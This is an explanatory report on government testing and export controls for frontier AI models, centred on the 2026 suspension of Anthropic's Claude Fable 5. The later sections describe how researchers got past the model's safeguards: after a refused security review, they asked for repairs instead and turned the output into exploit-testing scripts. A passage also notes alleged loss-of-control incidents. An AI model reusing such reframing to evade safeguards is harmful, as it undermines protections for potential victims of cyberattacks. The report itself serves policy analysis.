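# How AI developers contest government assessments of frontier model releases

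## Who assesses frontier models and how a developer can respond

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union now examine the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, sometimes before release and sometimes after. Officials examine what a model could help a malicious user do, such as break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen, and whether the developer's protections work. Some also check whether the developer has complied with the law. A government assessment is an official finding on any of these points, whether or not it binds the developer. A developer that disagrees with a finding has several options besides obeying or refusing, depending on who made the finding and under what power.

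### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when it is released. Most are large language models, systems that write text and computer code in response to a typed instruction, or prompt. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. The label dates quickly, and by September 2026 a stronger OpenAI model, Astra, was under government review.

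Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop people using a model for harm. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds other safeguards outside it. The most important of these external safeguards is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks potentially harmful requests or outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unblocks a specific behaviour.

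Officials who demonstrate a jailbreak have shown that a safeguard can fail, but not yet how much harm would follow. That depends on the capability gain, meaning what a user can do with the model that existing tools, including weaker models, would not allow. A developer can accept that the safeguard failed and still dispute how much harm would result.

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the US standards agency NIST in May 2026, explains that developers often give government testers models with safeguards reduced or removed. This testing reveals more about what a model can do at its worst than about what an ordinary customer could get out of the finished product, so a developer may accept the measurement and still reject a conclusion about release.

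### Four kinds of official act

The mildest step an assessing body can take is to publish a test result. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models (models whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run). A published result does not require anyone to act, but it can influence readers such as customers, journalists and officials with stronger powers. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, ministers list informing policy and guiding work with developers as uses for their institute's findings.

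Officials make a request when they ask a developer to do something it has no legal duty to do, such as supply a model for testing or delay a launch. The developer can legally refuse, but refusing may still have consequences. In its guide to the US review system, the technology publisher TechTarget doubted that participation would be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts.

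A developer is legally required to follow a binding order. The best-known example so far is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by private letter, as *Emergency Pod* recounts (Schneider, 2026). The bureau administers export controls, which are legal restrictions on sending a technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to it.

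A penalty punishes a past breach, most often with a fine. Some authorities can impose one themselves, while others must first win in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The lawsuit is only an allegation until a court rules, so it is not itself a penalty.

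The distinction affects what a developer can contest and where. Judicial review, a court's examination of whether a government decision was lawful, usually requires a decision with legal effect. A test report or a request seldom contains a decision that a judge could annul, so a company that objects to one has to make its case to the officials or the public.

### The assessing bodies and their powers

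The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. By mid-October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a September order, reported in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, in which President Donald Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

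According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate does not let it demand a model or stop a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements early, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

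The centre's standing within the government is unsettled. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. The article's claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too sweeping. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and in October the centre issued incident guidance with two security agencies.

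A developer that deals with CAISI also deals indirectly with government bodies that, unlike CAISI, have legal power. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security belong to the same department, and evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests. Information that a developer discloses voluntarily could therefore inform a legally binding order to that developer.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is larger, but it also tests models only by agreement with developers. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it is due another £120 million. But a House of Commons committee reported in November 2026 that ministers lacked statutory powers to gain access to models or to halt unsafe deployment. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* says the committee wants a separate regulator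 to hold such powers, with UK AISI supplying the technical evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had made a similar case in July, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August the government held that voluntary testing works, though eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not rule out legislation.

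The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, gives the European Commission the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. The Act calls the last step a "request", but a company that ignores it risks a fine, so it is in effect a binding order.

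Data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce EU privacy law, assess whether a company has handled personal data lawfully, not how dangerous its model is. They can forbid the company to process people's data, which may be enough to take a chatbot off a national market, and can fine it up to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

Private evaluators have no such powers. OpenAI has given four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its internal systems, and the White House announced that six companies would each hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These companies can limit what the evaluators see or end the arrangement. The evaluators' reports are not government assessments, but a developer or the government may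 cite them in a dispute over one.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Only the third of its five sections deals with the release of models. That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things.

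The first is a classified benchmarking process that tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies. The text does not mention CAISI, and its parent department is only consulted, through the director of NIST. However, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that CAISI plays a part in the resulting system.

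The second is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- (i) ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- (ii) give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- (iii) work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

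In item (ii), the order counts the 30 days back from a model's first release to outside partners. Several summaries misstate this as 30 days before public release, including EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* and *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues. The order sets no interval between release to partners and general release, so the wait before the public gets a model could be much longer than a month.

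The order limits the government less than it appears to. Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and a developer could quote that against an agency that claimed the order itself as authority to block a launch. But section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Fable 5 within two weeks of the signing. The order also gives developers little to enforce. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and there is no procedure for appeal. Section 5(c) rules out any right enforceable against the United States, so a developer could not sue under the order if a review overran its 30 days.

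The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the opposite weakness, which is that the system leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. It also says that developers who join should expect more probing questions about a model's design and training data. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders can't easily judge how far that is true because the White House has kept the finished framework confidential.

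Developers had contested the terms before any review took place. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials pushed to cut this to 14 days. EDUCAUSE reports that they argued a long window would slow product releases. The final figure was 30 days, much closer to their proposal than to the draft. But Trump had called off an earlier signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The industry may have persuaded him, or he may already have favoured a shorter window.

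### How a developer can respond

Seven responses recur in disputes over assessments. A company can combine them or move from one to another as a dispute develops.

| Response | What the developer does | Does it do what officials want? | Does it object in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Accepts the test, request or order without comment | Yes | No |
| Comply and object | Carries out the order and argues that it is wrong | Yes | Yes |
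| Negotiate a fix | Changes the safeguards or the launch plan to meet the concern | In part or in full | Usually not |
| Rebut the evidence | Disputes the test, or the conclusion officials draw from it | Either | Either |
| Deny jurisdiction | Argues that the authority's powers do not reach it | Usually not | Either |
| Withhold access | Declines to supply the model or information about it | No | Either |
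| Sue | Asks a court to suspend or annul the decision | Often, while the case runs | Yes |

Silent compliance is the hardest response to study because it may leave no trace. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that under the US framework, neither side has to publish a review's results or even disclose that the company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to reveal that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". Because others can comply without saying so, a count of public disputes will overstate how often developers object.

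Negotiating a fix can look like ordinary engineering. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's researchers working with Anthropic and OpenAI to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* adds that CAISI took part in the same effort. The companies had experts attack their defences for free, and the governments learned how well those defences held. It is harder to tell whether a given repair resulted from the government's work, since the developer might have found the same flaw alone.

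Withholding access only works where officials need the developer's consent. It does not stop an export control, and it achieves little for an open-weight model that any government can download. If a developer denies jurisdiction, the authority may disagree and go ahead, leaving the developer with a decision against it and no defence on the facts.

The last two columns of the table record separate choices. A company can take a model offline the day an order arrives and attack the order in the press that evening, while another can decline a test in a polite private letter. On a single scale from cooperative to confrontational, the first company would seem more hostile, even though it did what the government wanted. Officials may well react both to whether a company complies and to how it objects. An agency worried about a cyberattack has reason to care most about whether the model is still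 running, while a minister who has staked his reputation on the decision may mind the press statement more.

### Before and after launch

Each side's leverage depends on whether the model has launched. Before launch, the developer's main risk is delay. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and Hayes and colleagues warn that businesses which rely on new models may have to wait too. A month's delay can hurt the developer if a rival launches in the meantime. But nobody outside the company has built on the model yet, so the developer can rework its safeguards without breaking customers' software. The two sides can also keep any dispute private. Officials can make requests more easily at this stage, because a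 delay takes nothing away from existing users.

A limited release, which gives selected users the model before wider access follows, lies between the two positions. The developer earns some revenue and gathers evidence of how people use the model, while officials still have a say in how access expands.

After a full launch, a shutdown can lose the developer users as well as time, because it interrupts service to paying customers and gives them a reason to move to a competitor, perhaps permanently. Fable 5 already had users when Anthropic took it offline, though it had been public for only a few days. Users can also strengthen the developer's position, since officials who cut off a working product must answer to the businesses, and possibly the government departments, that relied on it. Outside researchers can also run their own tests after launch, so the official finding is no longer the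 only evidence.

Open-weight models are the exception. The Commons committee heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. After that point, an order to the developer may stop further distribution from its own site, but neither the order nor a fine retrieves the copies. Officials who want to prevent the harm have to act before the developer publishes the weights.

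## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Officials pressed the company to withdraw the model, and it declined. On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted who could use it, the first time the US government had limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic obeyed the order, objected publicly the same night, and negotiated until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Most accounts of the private talks come from unnamed people on the two sides, each of which had reason to blame the other.

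### Mistrust before the launch

In April Anthropic had released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only a small group of organisations because it could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. The programme, Project Glasswing, let companies behind critical infrastructure repair their systems first. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the programme's expansion damaged relations with Washington. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired named the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China.

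Officials were considering export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, relaying a Washington Post report, says that Anthropic took several days to name the extra organisations and that the administration began its review of controls during the delay. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. His ownership is a reason for caution because the story makes Amazon's later warning look less decisive. But the White House gave Axios a similar account for *They screwed us* (2026), saying that officials first threatened controls a couple of weeks before imposing them. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the developer had cut off the telecommunications company without any such threat.

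On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. US officials and UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic told the government about the launch several times and officials did not object. Anthropic later told Axios that it had explicit approval. It needed no federal licence to launch, so the lack of an objection was enough. If officials did approve the launch, they reversed their judgement within three days.

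### Amazon's warning

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company by June. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos.

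Reports disagree about who raised the subject. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. Herrera and Nolan spoke to two sources familiar with Amazon, who said Jassy mentioned the flaw during a scheduled call about something else and White House officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Both accounts could be true if Amazon's people counted that encouragement as a request. Amazon said publicly that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel", which hints at a request but doesn't confirm one.

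If officials had gone looking for weaknesses in Fable 5, the bypass may have given them a reason for a step that some of them already favoured, but if Jassy told them about it unprompted, the timing owes more to chance. He also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's, worried him. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name the companies.

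Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A White House official had earlier told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Neither official explained what the agencies had tested or for how long. The agencies had about a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the order.

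Some reports add that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass, but this claim seems to come from a misreading. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said officials suspected such a group of having gained access to Mythos, but he did not connect the group with the bypass. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) retold his story as a suspicion that the group had used the bypass, and Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* repeated that version. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass. The suspicion probably concerned SK Telecom, which Anthropic had admitted to the programme.

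### The talks of Friday 12 June

Senior officials, including Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, met on Friday morning. Around noon they asked to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other leaders while he was unavailable. Three calls followed. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not carry the risk of a universal jailbreak. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to take the model down, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

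The two sides describe those hours differently:

| Point in dispute | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Nearly 24 hours of effort, with officials "begging them for hours" | A 90-minute deadline and no begging | Cai and Haslett |
| What officials wanted | Voluntary removal, then joint work on the flaw | Removal of both models, with no request to work together | Cai and Haslett |
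| Information given | A warning about a specific bypass | A "national security threat", without details | Albergotti; Axios |
| Anthropic's answer | "This is not a real issue" | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue | Axios |

Neither version fully matches the reported times. The 24 hours cited by officials must run from Amazon's warning on Thursday to the order on Friday, which includes a night and a morning when officials were mostly consulting one another. If they first asked for Amodei at noon, they had a little over five hours to persuade him. However, one official told Axios that talks with the company had begun early on Friday, which would lengthen that period.

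Axios' source at Anthropic said the 90-minute ultimatum came in a call at 1 p.m., so it expired at 2:30, but the order came almost three hours after that. Anthropic was probably right that the first demand came with very little notice, and officials were probably right that they kept talking after the deadline.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw in Fable 5 or remove the model. "Dario refused," he added, in the post quoted by the Miami Herald. Herrera and Nolan also describe a choice between a fix and removal. But Anthropic needed to retrain a safeguard to block the technique, which it could hardly have done in an afternoon. With a deadline of hours, the administration was in practice demanding removal, at least until a fix was ready.

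### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order as a private letter to Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main requirement, that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach.

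Bloomberg reported that Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services might use. Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), read the same letter as saying that Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. The reports are compatible if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the law requires but left out the facts behind it. Anthropic complained about the missing facts, saying it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass.

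Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the bureau sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. So the government could act within a day, but no other department had to review the reasoning first.

The restriction reached Americans through the rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as exporting it. Blocking foreign internet addresses was therefore not enough, because a French engineer in Seattle needed a licence as much as one in Paris. Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities and had no reliable way to check them in real time. According to AI News' *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026), a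 copy of Wired's report, such a check would also have been hard to reconcile with users' privacy. The order took effect at once and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody.

The order left verified US citizens free to use the models, so Albergotti is strictly right that Anthropic "chose" to do this. But the company risked criminal penalties and had no way to verify citizenship, so it had little real choice that evening. The problem was less obvious for Mythos 5, which had few customers, but they also employed foreign staff. When Lutnick later readmitted selected organisations, he had to extend the permission to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude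 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told other developers to consider whether they now needed their own nationality controls.

### Objecting while obeying

Anthropic objected that same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), while saying that it was complying with the order. It disputed the evidence, arguing that other public models could find the same flaws. It also disputed the standard, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses and that recalling a model over one of them would halt new models across the industry. Finally, it criticised the procedure as neither transparent nor fair.

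Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to stop a dangerous launch, but it asked for that power to rest on a statutory process, which it had already been advocating. It also called the order a "misunderstanding", a word that let officials change course without admitting a mistake. The statement still irritated the administration, which, Axios reported, saw it as dismissing Amazon's findings. Axios also reported that Anthropic made matters worse by enlisting a security expert whom officials regarded as a political opponent.

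Sacks replied publicly for the administration on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, that earlier quarrels had played no part, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". He also said that officials hoped the flaw would be fixed and Fable 5 would be back on sale as soon as possible.

### From impasse to return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

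Outside pressure grew the same week. Dozens of security and industry figures signed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, quoted in *Your Cheat Sheet to Anthropic’s White House Drama* (2026), arguing that it was "dangerous" to take the best tools from defenders without good reason. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order's legal basis and evidence, and asked for answers by 26 June. Rep. Liccardo's office published the questions as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

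On the day of that letter, Politico reported that a deal was taking shape that included a joint method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. GMT8 Press (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic had sent Lutnick a proposal for closer cooperation and faster handling of security risks. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took part in the negotiations, which became daily.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown, citing "significant progress". He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. The version with fewer safeguards came back before the public one, which makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model. Lutnick also recorded Anthropic's commitment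 to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the licence requirements.

Fable 5 remained suspended for four more days. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier against the technique in Amazon's report, and CAISI tested it. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That is a broader aim than fixing one bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and it returned to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

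### What Anthropic promised

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its announcement of 30 June, Anthropic listed four commitments to the government:

- (i) early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the government's testers;
- (ii) prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, access to the safeguards built in response, and advance copies of its reports on threats;
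- (iii) dedicated teams and computing power for joint research on AI security;
- (iv) work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals, but did not say which was which. Early access was mostly existing work, since the company had collaborated with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years and officials had tested Fable 5 before launch. The new part seems to be wider access to the safeguards and the assignment of staff. The research commitment expands existing work, but Anthropic did not say by how much. The shared standard fits a policy the company already supported, although it had only just begun drafting the criteria for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

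The promise to report jailbreaks looks like the most substantial addition. In June, officials had learned of the bypass from Amazon, which had already told Anthropic. Under the new commitment, Anthropic would notify officials itself. Anthropic also agreed to join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 had set up four weeks earlier, so its participation can't have been long-standing practice.

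Lutnick described the deal more briefly in his letter, which Sobhan (2026) summarises from Reuters in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. He listed commitments to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments" or if circumstances changed. Before June, Anthropic could have ended its testing agreement without any stated penalty, but now breaking even its older promises could bring the controls back.

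*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing controls and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. So Anthropic got its product back without the fair and transparent process it had asked for on 12 June. But its published list does not include a promise to withdraw a model whenever officials ask, the demand it had resisted. The detailed terms are confidential and could contain something closer to that promise.

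Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary review. The order's effect on other developers may therefore outlast one company's commitments.

### What the suspension cost

Customers had Fable 5 for three days before losing it for about 18. They kept every other Claude model, so many could use a weaker one in the meantime. According to Spencer Fane, the interruption was too long for the credits that suppliers usually offer after a brief outage, but too short to give many customers a right to terminate. The firm advised customers to cover government shutdowns of a model in their contracts and to keep a substitute ready.

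Fable 5 was also somewhat less useful when it returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. Users also complained about subscription limits on Fable 5 use, though there is no evidence that the order caused those limits.

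No public figure shows how much revenue the suspension cost Anthropic. The company's annualised revenue (its recent rate of sales projected over a year) had passed $47 billion at the launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts it above $65 billion in July. The company clearly kept growing despite the suspension, but nobody knows how much Fable 5 would have earned in those weeks, so the suspension may still have slowed that growth.

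Foreign partners waited longest to regain access to Mythos 5. The approval of 26 June covered US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international Glasswing partners could have the model again. Some of them had wanted to use it to protect their own networks. European lawmakers described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. If foreign customers act on that view, it will hurt other US developers too. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that lasting restrictions would be bad for US technology companies generally.

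Anthropic was also preparing to go public. It had raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially for a listing. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* observed that a company can't easily list at such a price while a main product is off the market. The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion, partly because of the order. But FutureSearch expected Fable 5 to stay offline until about 22 July, and the model returned three weeks earlier, so the estimate soon lost much of its basis.

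Anthropic still planned to go public, and by October reports suggested a valuation of $2 trillion. Its listing documents told investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again, which could cause "significant reputational harm", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, which draws on Reuters. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so Washington's leverage in June came almost entirely from its power over the company's sales to other customers.

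### Did resistance bring the order, and did objecting end it?

Officials blame Anthropic for the order. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Sacks, who opposes most AI regulation, gave the same explanation under his own name. The order did directly follow Amodei's refusal.

Other evidence suggests that a similar order was already likely. Officials had threatened controls before Amazon's researchers reported anything. Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. On the night of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic could not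 have met that condition by being more cooperative on the phone.

Most likely, the administration was ready to act, and Amodei's answer determined when and how. Agreeing to withdraw Fable 5 would also have taken it offline, so refusing gained Anthropic only about nine hours of service after the 1 p.m. call. By agreeing, the company might have avoided the legal order, which carried a threat of penalties and restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 might also have returned sooner if officials had trusted Anthropic to make the repair.

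A dated draft of Lutnick's letter would help to test this. If the department wrote it before anyone spoke to Amodei, his refusal can't have been the main cause. Answers to the congressional questions of 18 June would also help, including those on when officials first raised their concerns and whether they sought a voluntary pause. So would a comparison with another developer, but only one that had withdrawn a launched model over a similar bypass. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 in the same month, but the model was not yet on general release, so the company had much less to lose.

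The evidence that public objection shortened the suspension is mostly timing. Anthropic's statement gave outside experts an argument to take up, and their open letter and the questions from Congress came before the first relaxation. Lutnick restored access for the Mythos 5 users on the day the four members of Congress had set for his reply. Officials also appear to have dropped their reported demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Anthropic had argued from the first night that no developer could meet it.

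But the talks were at an impasse four days after the statement appeared, and reports of progress began when Anthropic was offering closer cooperation. In his letters, Lutnick credited the company's engagement and commitments, but he had an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a concession by Anthropic, so his wording is not conclusive. Still, the sequence of events fits negotiation better than public pressure, and the few weeks the unnamed official had predicted on 12 June would have ended at about the same time anyway. Anthropic's technical staff could also have won the argument about perfect safeguards in private.

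Successive drafts of the agreement would better show whether the public campaign affected the outcome. If Anthropic's mid-June proposal already contained the final commitments, the remaining delay was probably for building and testing the classifier, and the campaign changed little. If officials dropped a demand just after the open letter or the questions from Congress, and their internal messages mention either one, the campaign deserves some credit.

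## The technical dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed the conclusion drawn from this finding. The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass let a user do and what officials could assume before anyone had fully tested it.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Most public knowledge of Amazon's report comes from one outside reader, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her a copy, which she described in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked three Claude models for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but it complied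 when the researchers asked for repairs instead. They then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, working by hand and in several stages.

As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the model had to find the flaws before it could fix them, so a user who couldn't get a list of flaws by asking could learn much the same from the fixes.

Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic initially mentioned an exploit. On 12 June, Anthropic described only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, it acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. The accounts may describe the same output, because a script that tests a fix often does so by attempting the attack. Still, an official comparing Anthropic's two statements could fairly conclude that the first omitted the most worrying detail.

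### Why Anthropic called the bypass minor

Anthropic began its argument on the night of the order, naming only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a comparison. Anthropic named more models on 30 June. The full argument has four steps:

- (i) The bypass was narrow. It unblocked one kind of task, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak.
- (ii) Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.
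- (iii) Every model tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The company named Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.
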